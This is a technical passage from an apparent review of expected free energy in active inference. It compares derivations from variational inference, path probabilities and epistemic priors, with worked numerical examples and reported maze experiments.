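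Their simulation has the same limitation, because it has no hidden state for the agent to learn about. They gave the agent a preference distribution with two peaks, at 1 and 4, and let it adjust its predicted outcomes freely. With the evidence objective, the predictions collapsed to a sharp spike at the higher peak, and with the divergence objective they matched both peaks almost exactly.

They also suggest that divergence objectives explain probability matching, the tendency of people to choose each option about as often as it pays off. If one option pays off 90 percent of the time and another 10 percent, people often choose the second about one time in ten, although always choosing the first would earn more. An agent that minimizes the divergence would mix the options to get rewards as often as it prefers. Choosing the better option 90 percent of the time produces a reward 82 percent of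 the time, so the agent would match probabilities if it preferred rewards 82 percent of the time. With a preference of 90 percent or more, it would always choose the better option, and with a preference of 50 percent, it would choose each equally often. The objective can therefore produce probability matching, but it doesn't explain why people would have the required preference.

The 2021 paper also concludes that G is an upper bound on the divergence objective only when the information gain is greater than the entropy of the outcomes. This condition should be reversed. G is risk plus ambiguity, and ambiguity can't be negative with discrete outcomes, so G is an upper bound on the risk over outcomes. For A, G is 0.548 and the risk is 0.223. With continuous outcomes, entropies can be negative, so G can fall below the risk.

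### The generalised free energy

Parr and Friston had proposed another replacement in *Generalised free energy and active inference*, the 2019 paper whose argument for low-G plans appeared earlier. It also treats future outcomes as hidden variables and uses one formula for perception and planning. The generalised free energy keeps the ordinary model and multiplies it by the preferences, as an extra factor (a move that a later section examines in detail). As Millidge and colleagues present it, the formula for a plan is

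generalised free energy(π) = Σ Q(o,s|π) [ln Q(o|π) + ln Q(s|π) − ln P(o|s) − ln P(s|π) − ln C(o)]

If the agent's beliefs about future states match its model's predictions, Q(s|π) and P(s|π) cancel. What remains is risk over outcomes plus ambiguity, which is G. The generalised free energy is then 0.548 for A and 0.778 for B, and the agent chooses A. (The formula leaves out the constant that would make the product of model and preferences add up to 1. That constant is 0.5 for A and 0.56 for B, so including it would change the scores, though A would still win.)

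Unlike G, the generalised free energy also works for outcomes that have already happened. Once an outcome is known, ln Q(o|π) is zero and Q(s|π) becomes the agent's current belief, so the formula becomes F plus a term for how undesirable that outcome is to the agent. The agent can't change the outcome, so this term doesn't affect which belief is best, and minimizing the formula leads to the correct posterior.

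The formula rewards information because of the same kind of mismatch as before. It averages over the joint distribution of outcomes and states, but the terms in the brackets treat the two as independent, with ln Q(o|π) + ln Q(s|π) instead of ln Q(o,s|π). Putting the joint distribution inside the brackets would add the information gain back, and A would score 0.916, its expected cost. Using the separate distributions for the weights as well would give 1.427, the valid Jensen bound from the previous section. Either change would remove the reward for information.

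Millidge and colleagues describe this as one of two differences between the generalised free energy and the free energy of the expected future, which has the joint distribution in both places. The other is that the generalised free energy adds preferences to an otherwise unbiased model, whereas the free energy of the expected future assumes a separate model in which the preferences have altered both the prior and the likelihood. They regard this second difference as more important. In the running example, however, the separate terms affect behavior more, because they make the agent choose A.

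### F and G side by side

Tanabe writes that variational and expected free energy are distinct quantities with different purposes. The comparison below uses preferences over outcomes and assumes that the agent's posterior is exact when the agent computes G. The figures are for option A.

| | Variational free energy, F | Expected free energy, G |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent varies | Its belief about the hidden state | Its plan |
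| What the agent already has | A model and one observed outcome | A model, a current belief and preferences; it averages over predicted outcomes |
| Belief in the formula | The belief after the outcome | The predicted belief before the outcome |
| Distribution that stands for preference | None; P(o) is the evidence | C(o), in the place where F has the evidence |
| Bound | Never below the surprisal of the outcome | Never above the expected cost; with discrete outcomes, never below the risk over outcomes |
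| Sign of information | Plus: the change of belief adds 0.368 nats, as complexity | Minus: the expected change of belief subtracts 0.368 nats, as information gain |

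## The derivation from the probabilities of paths

The derivations covered so far start from an agent with a model and preferences. Friston and his co-workers have also tried to derive G from physics, without assuming an agent at the outset. They take a physical system subject to forces and noise, and ask how probable each of its possible histories is. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022) conclude in *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* that, for a certain kind of system, the G of a course of action is exactly the negative log probability that the system will take it.

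### A system with a boundary

The derivation starts from the Langevin equation of statistical physics. This equation splits the motion of every variable in a system into a flow, which depends on the system's current state, and a random fluctuation. For a speck of dust in a draught, the draught produces the flow and collisions with air molecules produce the fluctuations.

Friston and colleagues sort the variables into four groups. Internal states lie inside the thing of interest, external states lie outside it, and sensory and active states form the boundary. In their example of a single cell, the sensory states are the cell's surface, and the active states are the protein filaments beneath it that move the membrane. External states do not directly influence active or internal states, and internal states do not directly influence sensory or external states. Inside and outside can therefore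 affect each other only through the boundary, which is called a Markov blanket. Someone who knew the boundary's whole history would learn nothing more about the inside from the outside, or the reverse. Anything with such a boundary is called a particle, even a person.

Each path, or possible history of the system, has a probability given the starting state, and the path action is the negative logarithm of that probability. The action grows with the square of any departure from the flow, divided by the variance of the fluctuations. Suppose a variable moves one unit per second faster than the flow for one second. If the fluctuations have a variance of 1, this adds 0.5 nats to the path action, so the path is 0.61 times as probable as one that follows the flow. With a variance of 0.1, it adds 5 nats, and the path is 0.007 times as probable. The path of least action is the one the system takes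 when every fluctuation is zero.

For each sensory state there is a most likely internal state and a probability distribution over external states. Friston and colleagues pair the two and treat the internal state as encoding a belief about external states. This belief is exact by definition, so the variational free energy, F, equals the surprisal. They ask whether calling this inference is "just teleological window-dressing", and reply that the equations match those of a Bayesian filter, a standard engineering method for tracking a hidden quantity from noisy data. But F only covers how the system responds from moment to moment, so they turn to whole paths to describe anything like planning.

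### From path action to G

The external path now plays the part of the hidden state, the sensory path that of the outcome, and the joint path of the active and internal states that of the plan. The letters s, o and π can therefore keep their earlier meanings. (Friston and colleagues use s for sensory states and π for all the particle's states, which makes their formulas easy to misread next to those in other papers.)

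The particle's belief about the current external state gives a probability for every future path, and this predictive distribution is Q. Because the belief is exact, Q is the same as the system's true distribution, p, given the particle's starting state. The derivation then runs as follows:

1. Since Q and p are the same, the average of ln [p(s,π) / Q(s,π)] is zero.
2. Splitting both distributions shows that the average of ln p(π|s) + ln p(s) − ln Q(s|π) − ln Q(π) is zero.
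3. For a particle with no fluctuations of its own, ln p(π|s) and ln p(o|s) have the same average, so one can replace the first with the second.
4. The last term, −ln Q(π), is the path action. The others, averaged over the external and sensory paths that go with π, make up −G(π), where

G(π) = Σ Q(o,s|π) [ln Q(s|π) − ln p(s) − ln p(o|s)]

5. The average difference between the path action and G is therefore zero, and Friston and colleagues conclude that the two are equal for every path.

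This G is the state version, risk over states plus ambiguity, with p(s) where the earlier formula had the preferences C(s).

The third step depends on what Friston and colleagues call precise particles, whose sensory, active and internal states have vanishingly small fluctuations. The external states can have fluctuations of any size. Given the external path, the uncertainty about the particle's whole path equals the uncertainty about o plus the uncertainty about π that remains once o is known. It also equals the uncertainty about π plus the uncertainty about o that remains once π is known. For a precise particle, both remainders are zero, so the conditional entropies H[o|s] and H[π|s] are equal.

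Friston and colleagues argue that large living things are roughly precise, because noise averages out over many small parts. Single neurons are noisy, but the combined activity of thousands of them is nearly noiseless. However, precision alone doesn't distinguish living things from inanimate ones. Friston's monograph *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019) uses the same noiseless limit to recover the classical mechanics of balls and planets. There he applies it to things whose internal states are too disorganised to synchronise with their surroundings, which he describes as "inert and lifeless".

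### Does the equality hold for every path?

The entropies in the third step and the difference in the fifth are averages over all paths. Friston and colleagues move from the average to individual paths by writing the average difference as a KL divergence between Q(π) and e^(−G). A KL divergence of zero means that two probability distributions are identical, but e^(−G) is a probability distribution only if it sums to 1 over all paths.

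The inference fails without that condition. Suppose a particle has two equally probable paths, each with a path action of 0.693, and their G values are 0.193 and 1.193. The average G is also 0.693, so the supposed divergence is zero, yet G differs from the path action by half a nat for both paths. The sum of e^(−G) is 1.128. In general, if the averages agree, Jensen's inequality makes this sum at least 1, and it is exactly 1 only when G equals the path action for every path. The sum for options A and B was 1.037, so if those are the agent's only plans, their G values cannot both be path actions.

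The conclusion still follows for precise particles, because precision is a stronger condition than the equality of two averages. If the particle has no fluctuations, its starting state and the external path together determine everything it senses and does. For example, suppose a light outside the particle turns green a quarter of the time and red otherwise, and the particle always takes option A after green and option B after red. A still leads to "good" 50 percent of the time and B 60 percent, but now all the randomness is in the external states.

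| | Option A (after green) | Option B (after red) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the path | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Path action | 1.386 | 0.288 |
| Risk over external paths | 1.386 | 0.288 |
| Ambiguity | 0 | 0 |
| G | 1.386 | 0.288 |

Learning that the particle took A rules out every external path with a red light and multiplies the probability of each remaining path by four. The risk is therefore ln 4, or 1.386, which is the negative log probability of A. For any number of paths, conditioning on π divides the probability of every compatible external path by p(π), so the risk is −ln p(π).

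*Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022) gives a second derivation that avoids the gap by treating each path separately from the start. It leaves two extra terms, the uncertainties about π and about o, each given the other paths, and these cancel. If one counts paths on a fine grid, both are zero. For continuous paths, both go to minus infinity as the fluctuations shrink, so the cancellation depends on the grid-like measure of entropy that the paper uses.

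The equality fails if the particle's responses are a little noisy. Suppose the particle responds to the light correctly only 90 percent of the time. It then takes A with probability 0.3 and B with probability 0.7, so the path actions are 1.204 and 0.357. The G values are 0.554 and 0.174, less than half as large, though they still rank the options in the right order here.

### A derivation without ambiguity

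The ambiguity row would contain zeros in any example where the external path fixes everything the particle senses, because no uncertainty about sensations is left. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* keeps ambiguity in the formula and suggests that it makes paths into dark rooms improbable, since a dark room offers no precise information. But a precise particle's ambiguity is also zero in a dark room.

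In *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things*, Friston and colleagues acknowledge that the term is redundant for such particles, but write that applications keep it so that the simulated agent will seek out unambiguous situations. The 2022 review includes an example in which a simulated viewer has to decide whether a face is upright, inverted or rotated. The viewer makes eight eye movements, choosing each by minimizing G, and grows more confident as it goes. The authors use this to illustrate the part of G that resolves ambiguity, the part that their derivation sets to zero.

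One can still describe a noisy sensor as precise by counting its noise as a fast-changing external state, as Friston and colleagues suggest. But information about the noise then counts as information gain, so in the running example the outcome of A would be informative about its noise as well as the context. The information gain would rise to the full entropy of the outcome, which is 0.693 for A and 0.673 for B. With the earlier preferences over outcomes, G would be 0.223 for A and 0.105 for B, and the agent would choose B. The free energy of the expected future gave the same scores, which treat a coin toss as being as valuable as an informative test.

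### From a bound to no bound

The path derivation also changes the claim made about G. Earlier papers on active inference had presented G as an upper bound on expected surprisal, but the inequality was in the wrong direction. In 2022, Friston and colleagues kept the bound for F but wrote that "expected free energy is not a bound". On this account the two are "fundamentally different kinds of functionals". F depends on a distribution over states, and G on a distribution over paths. Da Costa's doctoral thesis, *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2023), repeats the statement and the derivation, but sets the fluctuations to exactly zero instead of letting them approach it.

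The equality is a stronger claim than the old bound, but it concerns the surprisal of the particle's own path, not the surprisal of outcomes. In the example with the light, the expected surprisal of the sensory path, which is the expected cost in this derivation, is 2.079 for A and 0.961 for B. G is lower than the expected cost in both cases, by the information gain, as it was for the agent in earlier sections. So the bound still fails, but the path derivation doesn't need it.

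Da Costa nevertheless introduces G as the analogue of F for trajectories, and Friston and colleagues call the two formally similar. In the path derivation, however, the justification for G does not come from F.

### What "preference" means here

An engineer who builds an agent chooses its preferences, whereas the path derivation uses p(s), which describes what typically happens around the particle. It is the probability of each external path given the particle's starting state, averaged over everything the particle might do. Friston and colleagues note that the literature often calls this distribution "prior preferences" because it supplies the priors of the model that characterises the particle's behavior. In the second derivation, the distribution over sensory paths has the same role.

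Under this definition, a low G means only that a path is common, and a common path can be bad for the particle. If option A led to disaster every time, its G would still be 1.386, because the light would still turn green a quarter of the time. In this sense, a fish that spends its life in a dark cave "prefers" the dark, and a chronically ill patient "prefers" to be ill.

The definition also makes G circular as a guide to choosing plans. Calculating G for a plan requires p(s), which is an average over plans weighted by how often the particle takes each one. The calculation therefore already contains the probabilities it is supposed to explain. If the light were green 90 percent of the time, G would be 0.105 for A and 2.303 for B, and the particle would look as if it preferred A. The path actions of a precise particle equal G whatever these frequencies are, whether the particle behaves sensibly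 or foolishly.

Friston and colleagues are fairly open about this, and compare the free energy principle to the principle of least action in physics, which "does not tell you how to throw a ball" but lets a physicist simulate the ball's flight. Their claim about G is that precise particles will look as if they are minimising risk and resolving ambiguity. In the follow-up paper they add that an observer can measure only the boundary directly, never the internal states, and so can say only that the inside looks as if it is inferring the outside.

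The same paper tries to get closer to real planning with "strange particles". A strange particle's active states do not directly influence its internal states, so the internal states can track the particle's actions only through the effects of those actions on its sensory states. Friston and colleagues describe such a particle as inferring what it is doing. It looks as if it believes it is noiseless and so expects to follow paths with low G. This resembles the self-consistency argument, in which an agent carries out the plan it believes it is following. The description is still "as if", and the expected paths still come from the system's own typical behavior.

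A designer who wants to use G has to reverse the argument, writing down the desired paths first and then choosing the plan with the lowest score. The identity between G and path action doesn't guarantee that this plan will produce those paths. In the running example, the preferences give "good" a probability of 0.8, but A produces it 50 percent of the time and B 60 percent, so any mix of the two will produce it between 50 and 60 percent of the time. No particle with only these two options could have 0.8 as its typical frequency of "good", so the path derivation does not apply to this agent. The agent can still use G as a score, but doing so needs a different justification.

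### Objections to the underlying physics

The path version grew partly out of criticism of earlier versions. Those versions relied on a steady state, which is a fixed probability distribution over states that the system settles into. In *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020) found several errors in the argument that Friston published in 2013.

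Friston's 2013 paper defined the boundary between internal and external states by which variables influence which. Later papers instead required internal and external states to be statistically independent once the boundary's state is known. Biehl and colleagues showed that neither condition implies the other. They constructed a linear system of four variables that obeys the rule about influences, but whose internal and external variables still depend on each other when the boundary's state is known. A second system meets the independence condition but breaks the rule about influences.

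They also disproved the central lemma of the 2013 paper, which held that one can always write the motion of the active and internal states as a descent on a variational free energy whose beliefs depend only on the internal states. No such free energy exists for their counterexamples, which satisfy both definitions of the boundary. Even in systems where one does exist, the belief can be arbitrarily far from the correct posterior. The original proof had assumed that the divergence between the belief and the posterior must be zero because it doesn't change as the internal states vary, but it could also be constant at a positive value.

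Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020), in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, replied that some of these points "are correct and none confound" the principle. They restricted it to boundaries that arise from sparse influences, and ruled out certain circular flows between the particle's inner variables and those outside. They conceded that the early papers had not made this condition explicit, and that the 2019 monograph contained at least one technical error. They treated the gap between belief and posterior as the difference between exact and approximate inference. Their defence of a narrower principle is reasonable, but in making it they conceded that the original statement was too broad.

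Biehl and colleagues had already noted that their counterexamples don't apply to newer versions, in which the belief depends on the most likely internal state given the boundary, instead of the actual internal state. But the actual state may spend little time near the most likely one. Precise particles avoid this problem because they have no fluctuations, so the two states coincide. Even then, the most likely internal state is a function of the boundary's state, so it can't carry more information about the outside than the boundary does. Biehl and colleagues therefore question how far it is the internal states that encode the belief.

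In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021) tested the principle on linear systems. They found that the version based on states reveals little about the behavior of many physical systems, and that the equations for how a system's most likely state moves are ambiguous.

In *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022) discussed where this ambiguity arose in earlier papers, but argued that the critics had misread how surprisal and variational free energy relate, especially where each reaches its minimum. In *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, Sakthivadivel (2022) judged the critics' derivations largely correct and the state-based version of the principle unsuitable for certain simple systems. He conjectured that a path-based version would restore the principle's explanatory power.

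The path version removes one of the objections, because independence between the inside and outside paths follows directly from the rule about influences, without requiring a steady state. Da Costa now regards this as the proper way to define a boundary. The general claim that a boundary between paths also gives a boundary between states is still a conjecture with partial proofs.

These disputes matter more to the claim that physics explains why agents that minimize G exist than to someone building such an agent. Biehl and colleagues state that their objections don't affect work that assumes such an agent from the start. For precise particles, the equality between G and path action still holds, because it uses only the true probabilities of paths. It would hold even if the internal states encoded nothing. The objections put in doubt whether Q describes anything the particle believes.

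## Expected free energy as variational inference on an altered model

The derivations so far start from an ordinary model and try to reach G. A group at Eindhoven University of Technology, including Bert de Vries, Wouter Nuijten and Thijs van de Laar, instead keeps variational free energy as the objective and alters the model until its free energy contains G. They presented this approach in April 2025 in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, and a revised version with experiments appeared in 2026.

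### Adding factors to the model

In this approach, the plan and the future outcomes are hidden variables, just like the states. The agent has a model P(o,s,π) = P(o|s) P(s|π) P(π) and looks for a joint belief q(o,s,π). The group multiplies the model by three extra factors:

- a preference prior over hidden states, C(s)
- a prior on plans, ε(π) = exp(H[q(s|π)]), which favors plans that could lead to many different states
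- a prior on states, ε(s) = exp(−H[q(o|s)]), which favors states with predictable outcomes

They call the priors written with ε "epistemic priors". The free energy of the altered model is

F = Σ q(o,s,π) ln [q(o,s,π) / (P(o,s,π) C(s) ε(π) ε(s))]

The logarithm turns the product into a sum, so each extra factor adds its own term. The prior on plans adds −Σ q(π) H[q(s|π)], which equals Σ q(π) q(s|π) ln q(s|π). Together with the preference term, −Σ q(s) ln C(s), this gives the average risk over states:

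Σ q(π) q(s|π) ln [q(s|π) / C(s)]

The prior on states adds Σ q(s) H[q(o|s)], which is the average ambiguity. Everything else is the divergence of the belief from the original model, so

F = Σ q(π) G(π) + KL[q(o,s,π) ‖ P(o,s,π)]

Here G is the state version of expected free energy, which is risk over states plus ambiguity. The group calls the KL divergence "complexity". The proof assumes that a plan affects outcomes only through the states.

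To find the best probabilities for the plans, split the complexity into a part for the choice of plan and a part B(π) for what the agent expects to follow from it:

F = Σ q(π) [ln q(π) − ln P(π) + G(π) + B(π)]

This is lowest when q(π) is proportional to P(π) exp(−G(π) − B(π)). B(π) is zero if the agent predicts states and outcomes exactly as its model does. If the plans also have equal prior probability, q(π) is the usual softmax of −G(π).

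In the running example, the agent's preferences again assign a probability of 0.875 to the first context. The prior on plans is 2 for both options, because neither changes the context. The prior on states is 0.72 for A's states and 0.51 for B's. G is 0.738 for A and 1.086 for B, as before. The agent chooses A with a probability of 0.59, which follows from a softmax of −G that the self-consistency argument couldn't produce.

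### Any cost can be written as a prior

The identity is correct, but the same kind of identity holds for any other score c(π). Multiplying the model by e^(−c(π)) gives a new model whose free energy is the average of c plus complexity, and the best plan probabilities are the softmax of −c. The score could be the expected cost, the free energy of the future or an arbitrary number assigned to each plan.

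Reversing the sign in the prior on states, so that it becomes exp(+H[q(o|s)]), gives risk minus ambiguity. This is still variational inference in the same sense, but the scores are now 0.088 for A and −0.260 for B, so the agent prefers B, the noisier option.

The theorem therefore shows that planning with G can take the form of minimizing F, but not that an agent that minimizes F must plan with G. As the 2026 version acknowledges, the epistemic priors are "constructed so that the VFE decomposes into expected plan costs" (VFE is variational free energy). Choosing these priors over others needs a separate justification, such as how well the resulting agents perform.

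### Priors that depend on the belief

An ordinary prior is fixed before inference begins, whereas the epistemic priors are entropies of q, the belief the agent is still inferring. Waldeck (2026), in *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing*, observes that G isn't the variational free energy of any fixed model, because the agent's own conditional probabilities appear inside G's logarithm.

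The simplest way around this is to keep the agent's predictions the same as the original model's and optimize only the choice of plan. The epistemic priors are then fixed numbers, and the results above follow. But the agent has to compute the entropy of the predicted states for every plan, which the method was meant to avoid.

Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues (2025), in *A Message Passing Realization of Expected Free Energy Minimization*, instead alternate between computing the priors from the current belief and running ordinary inference with those priors. They warn that this may not converge. A third method minimizes F over the whole belief at once, including the belief's effect on the priors.

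These methods give different answers in the example:

| Method | Belief in the first context, given A | Predicted probability of "good" in the first context | Probability of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions held to the model | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.59 |
| Priors recomputed between rounds | 0.875 | 0.9 | 0.59 |
| Everything minimized at once | 0.726 | 1 | 0.60 |

The agent can't influence the context and has no evidence about it, so the right belief is 0.5. In the other two methods, the agent's preference for the first context raises its estimate of the probability that it is in that context. Researchers call this optimistic inference. It doesn't change the ranking here, but it could if one plan depended on luck more than another.

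The prediction of 1 in the last row comes from the ambiguity term. For each state, F contains KL[q(o|s) ‖ P(o|s)] + H[q(o|s)], which simplifies to −Σ q(o|s) ln P(o|s). This is lowest when the agent puts all its probability on the most likely outcome, so the agent reduces ambiguity by believing that its observations will be clearer than they are. Nuijten and Lukashchuk (2025), in *Active Inference is a Subtype of Variational Inference*, found that the outcome entropy makes the objective degenerate when each part of the model has its own local belief. They rewrote the entropy using an auxiliary distribution, which makes the equations workable but doesn't move the minimum, because the rewriting is exact.

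Normalizing the priors causes a smaller problem. The normalizer of ε(π) is the sum of exp(H[q(s|π)]) over all plans, so it's constant only if the beliefs about states stay fixed. But the 2026 version treats it as a constant that can't affect the result.

### The entropy correction for planning

Even with a fixed model, ordinary inference is not quite planning. Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues (2024), in *What type of inference is planning?*, compare several kinds of inference that researchers have used to plan. Marginal inference, for example, adds up the probabilities of all possible sequences, while maximum a posteriori inference finds the single most probable one. They show that these kinds share one objective and differ only in its entropy terms. Planning has its own entropy terms, and one obtains it from marginal inference by adding a penalty for uncertainty about actions:

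Σₜ H[q(aₜ|sₜ₋₁)]

To see why planning needs this correction, suppose an agent chooses one of two rooms and then pulls one of three levers. In the first room, the levers give "good" with probabilities of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1. In the second room, every lever gives "good" with probability 0.6. With C(good) at 0.8, the expected cost is 0.362 for the best lever in the first room and 0.778 for every lever in the second, so the agent should go to the first room.

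Under marginal inference, the agent picks the second room. The cost of a room is the minimum over q(a) of Σ q(a) [ln q(a) + ln 3 + cost(a)], which is 0.954 for the first room and 0.778 for the second. The ln q(a) term lowers the cost when q(a) is spread over several levers, so in the first room the agent expects to pull one of the bad levers 40 percent of the time. The correction cancels that term, and the agent then expects to pull the best lever. The costs become 0.362 + ln 3 and 0.778 + ln 3, so the agent picks the first room.

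The correction addresses the agent's own choices but not optimism about the world. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues include a risk parameter in their objective. At its ordinary value the planner is risk-seeking, and as the parameter goes to zero the objective becomes expected reward. They also find that the uncorrected kinds of inference work well only when the environment has little randomness.

Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues (2026), in *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?*, rewrite the epistemic priors as entropy corrections too. If the model has no unknown parameters, the priors add the entropy of each outcome given its state and subtract the entropy of each state given the previous state and action. The paper concludes that planning with G requires the planning correction as well as the epistemic priors. This qualifies the original theorem, whose free energy doesn't include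 that correction.

### One algorithm for perception and planning

The practical argument for the altered model is stronger than the theoretical one. Van de Laar and colleagues had earlier subtracted an information term from the free energy, but only in the part of the model about the future. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* objects that this requires programmers to write two sets of calculations for each part of a model, one for inference and one for planning. With epistemic priors, the same algorithm can do both.

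That algorithm is message passing. A model usually breaks into factors that each involve only a few variables, and each factor sends its neighbors a summary of what it implies about the variables they share, so the agent never has to build a table of every combination of the variables' values. The agent can also stop early and still have a usable answer, which helps if it has to act within milliseconds.

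For a small maze with a planning horizon of four steps, a full table of beliefs needs 180,256 numbers. The size of the table grows exponentially with the horizon, while the size of a belief that factorizes over time grows only linearly. Nuijten and Lukashchuk point out that the factorized approach still scales with the square of the number of states, which is a serious limit in large environments.

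Part of the advantage is lost because the priors depend on the belief. Some entropy corrections have a plus sign and others a minus sign, so the algorithm has to balance minimizing and maximizing, which the usual convergence guarantees don't cover. Nuijten and colleagues slow the updates to keep them stable, and have to set the amount of slowing by hand for each environment.

### Experiments

The 2026 version of *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* tests the idea in three environments. The first is a T-shaped maze with a reward in one of its two arms and a location with a cue that shows which one.

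The Reactivity Maze adds random transitions. A knob with settings from 0 to 4 sets how often the agent's moves succeed, and a failed move puts the agent in a safe area that it can't leave. Ending at the right location with the knob at 4 earns 1 point, ending at the wrong one loses 1, and ending in the safe area earns 0.33. A cue reveals the right location, but the agent's next move takes it from the cue to a random location, so the right move after that depends on where it lands.

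In the third environment, DoorKey, the agent sees only a three-by-three window of a grid and must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The table covers 200 episodes in each maze and 100 in DoorKey.

| Method | T-maze success | Reactivity Maze success | Reactivity Maze mean reward | DoorKey success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences and epistemic priors | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 89% |
| Preferences only | 48% | 0% | 0.33 | 4% |
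| Preferences and planning correction | 52% | 17% | 0.18 | 89% |
| Sophisticated Inference (a tree search over future beliefs) | 100% | 94% | 0.96 | could not run |
| Standard G over fixed plans | 100% | 61% | 0.56 | could not run |

In the mazes, the agents without an information term never visited the cue. The agent using standard G visited it in every T-maze episode but in only 66 percent of Reactivity Maze episodes. No fixed sequence of actions suits every place where the agent might land after the cue. The agent with epistemic priors has a belief about its action in each state, so it can plan to adapt its actions to where it lands.

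In the experiments, the unknown reward location is a parameter of the model, not a hidden state. The agent's curiosity about the cue depends on this choice, because the state version of G rewards learning about parameters but not about states.

The method can run on DoorKey, where the standard G planner and tree search can't because those implementations need to list every state and observation. The objective with epistemic priors succeeded 89 percent of the time there, compared with 4 percent for preferences alone. By the paper's own definitions, that objective doesn't contain the planning correction, so the priors evidently provided some of the same benefit. This conflicts with the paper's conclusion that the correction is necessary on DoorKey and that the priors "neither help nor hinder". The priors also made the agent a little slower, at 30.7 steps per episode compared with 27.3.

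In the T-maze, F appeared to have settled after about 500 optimization steps, but the agent needed about 1,500 before it reliably went to the cue. In some DoorKey conditions, F rose during optimization, which is not surprising if the priors change along with the belief.

Nuijten and colleagues then combined the epistemic and planning corrections and ran 1,000 episodes in each of three other environments. In Frozen Lake, the agent can switch on a scanner that makes all later observations clearer. The combined method reached the goal in 95.9 percent of episodes, the alternating method from 2025 in 95.6 percent, and methods without information terms in 50 to 55 percent.

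In RockSample, the agent can check whether a rock is valuable, but each check gives only one noisy reading. With the full method, the agent earned an average reward of 4.01. With every other method, it walked straight to the exit for a reward of 1. In Wumpus World, a cave with hidden hazards, the full method succeeded 40.7 percent of the time and the alternating method 5.0 percent. The alternating method also leaves out the novelty term, so these comparisons don't show how much of the gain comes from the better algorithm.

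### When the agent must learn its model

If the model has unknown parameters θ, the theorem requires another epistemic prior, exp(KL[q(θ|o,s) ‖ q(θ|s)]), which rewards outcomes that inform the agent about θ. The April 2025 and 2026 versions assign different values to this information.

For an untried option whose chance of a good outcome could be anything from 0 to 1, the agent's uncertainty about the next outcome is 0.693 nats. The novelty worked out earlier accounts for 0.193 of this, and the other 0.5 would remain even if the agent knew the chance. The 2025 version counts the full 0.693 as ambiguity and subtracts 0.193 as novelty, leaving 0.5. Nuijten and Lukashchuk noticed that parts of the two priors cancel and called for a revision. The 2026 version counts only 0.5 as ambiguity but still subtracts 0.193, leaving 0.307.

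The later version therefore counts the information about parameters twice, whereas the usual formula, expected cost minus information gain, counts it once. Waldeck's formula also has a factor of two. Waldeck writes that this is "no double count" because the ambiguity prior and the novelty prior each contribute one unit. That explains where the factor comes from, but not why an agent should value the same information twice.

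Waldeck extends the method to agents that learn the probabilities in their models by counting what they see. The standard way to keep such counts simple is to treat beliefs about parameters as independent of states and outcomes. But then no imagined outcome can change those beliefs, so the novelty term is zero. Waldeck instead gives each future step its own copy of the parameter beliefs, frozen at the current counts. An imagined outcome adds one count to that step's copy and affects no other step. The drawback is that expected novelty doesn't decline over a plan, and adding up G over steps causes the same error.

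In one of Waldeck's mazes, a short route passes through fog and a longer route is clear, but the agent doesn't know at first what it will observe in each place. Over 100 episodes, the full method reached the goal 95.8 times on average, compared with 81.4 for preferences with the planning correction and 47.4 for preferences alone. In another maze, the agent has to learn where unfamiliar doors lead. The full method succeeded in all 300 episodes, while the agent with only preferences and the planning correction took a risky route and succeeded in about half.

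With the ambiguity penalty but without the novelty terms, the agent in the foggy maze never reached the goal. Every unvisited place looked as ambiguous as possible, so the agent kept bumping into the wall beside its starting point. Waldeck adds that the method helps only when the agent can survive exploring, the unknown region is small and better knowledge would change the route.

### Information as a constraint

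Wouter Kouw, a co-author of the April 2025 version, has since argued that goals and curiosity describe what an agent wants and shouldn't appear in its model as prior knowledge. In *Expected free energy as an information constraint on the Bethe Lagrangian* (August 2026), he requires the agent's predictions to follow its model, which removes the optimism described above. With preferences over outcomes, the free energy is then the expected cost plus the divergence of the plan probabilities from their prior. Kouw minimizes this while requiring the agent to expect at least a certain amount of information gain.

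A constraint of this kind has a multiplier, γ, that measures how hard it binds. The solution makes the probability of a plan proportional to

P(π) exp(−expected cost + γ × information gain)

With γ at 0 the agent ignores information, and with γ at 1 the formula is the softmax of −G. The agent finds the value of γ that just satisfies the constraint, rather than choosing it directly.

Kouw sets the required information equal to the entropy of the preference distribution. In the running example, the result depends heavily on how strongly the agent prefers "good":

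| C(good) | Required information | Multiplier γ | Probability of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.500 | at its cap | 1.00 |
| 0.95 | 0.199 | 1.23 | 0.54 |
| 0.99 | 0.056 | 0 | 0.39 |

Option A offers only 0.368 nats, so the requirement in the top row can't be met. The multiplier then grows without limit, and Kouw caps it at 1,000. The agent picks the most informative option almost regardless of cost. In the bottom row, the agent already expects to learn enough, so the constraint has no effect. Kouw describes the weight on information as "solved rather than tuned", but the solution depends on the required amount of information, which the paper doesn't derive. It is also hard to see why an agent with vaguer preferences should need to learn more.

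In the T-maze, Kouw confirmed that the constrained agent with γ = 1 assigns plans the same probabilities as the standard G agent, to within rounding error. A second task placed the cue in a dead end, several steps away from both possible goals. The constrained agent visited the cue in all 200 trials and reached the right goal in 84 percent of them, while the standard G agent never visited the cue and reached the right goal in 45 percent. The constraint in this test required more information than any plan could supply, so the multiplier was at its cap, and the result mostly shows that an agent with a very large weight on information will seek it.

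In a third task, the agent could learn either where a gate led or which goal held the reward. The constrained agent probed the gate for 29 trials and then went to the cue every time. A standard G planner that valued learning about parameters switched sooner and made the right choice in 95.5 percent of trials, compared with 90.5 percent for the constrained agent. This planner counts information only once, so the extra unit in the 2026 formula isn't needed to make an agent curious.

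Standard G also did better in the dead-end task once Kouw changed the preferences to penalize the wrong goal so heavily that waiting was better than guessing. The agent then visited the cue every time and reached the right goal in 199 of the 200 trials.

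## Expected free energy compared with expected utility

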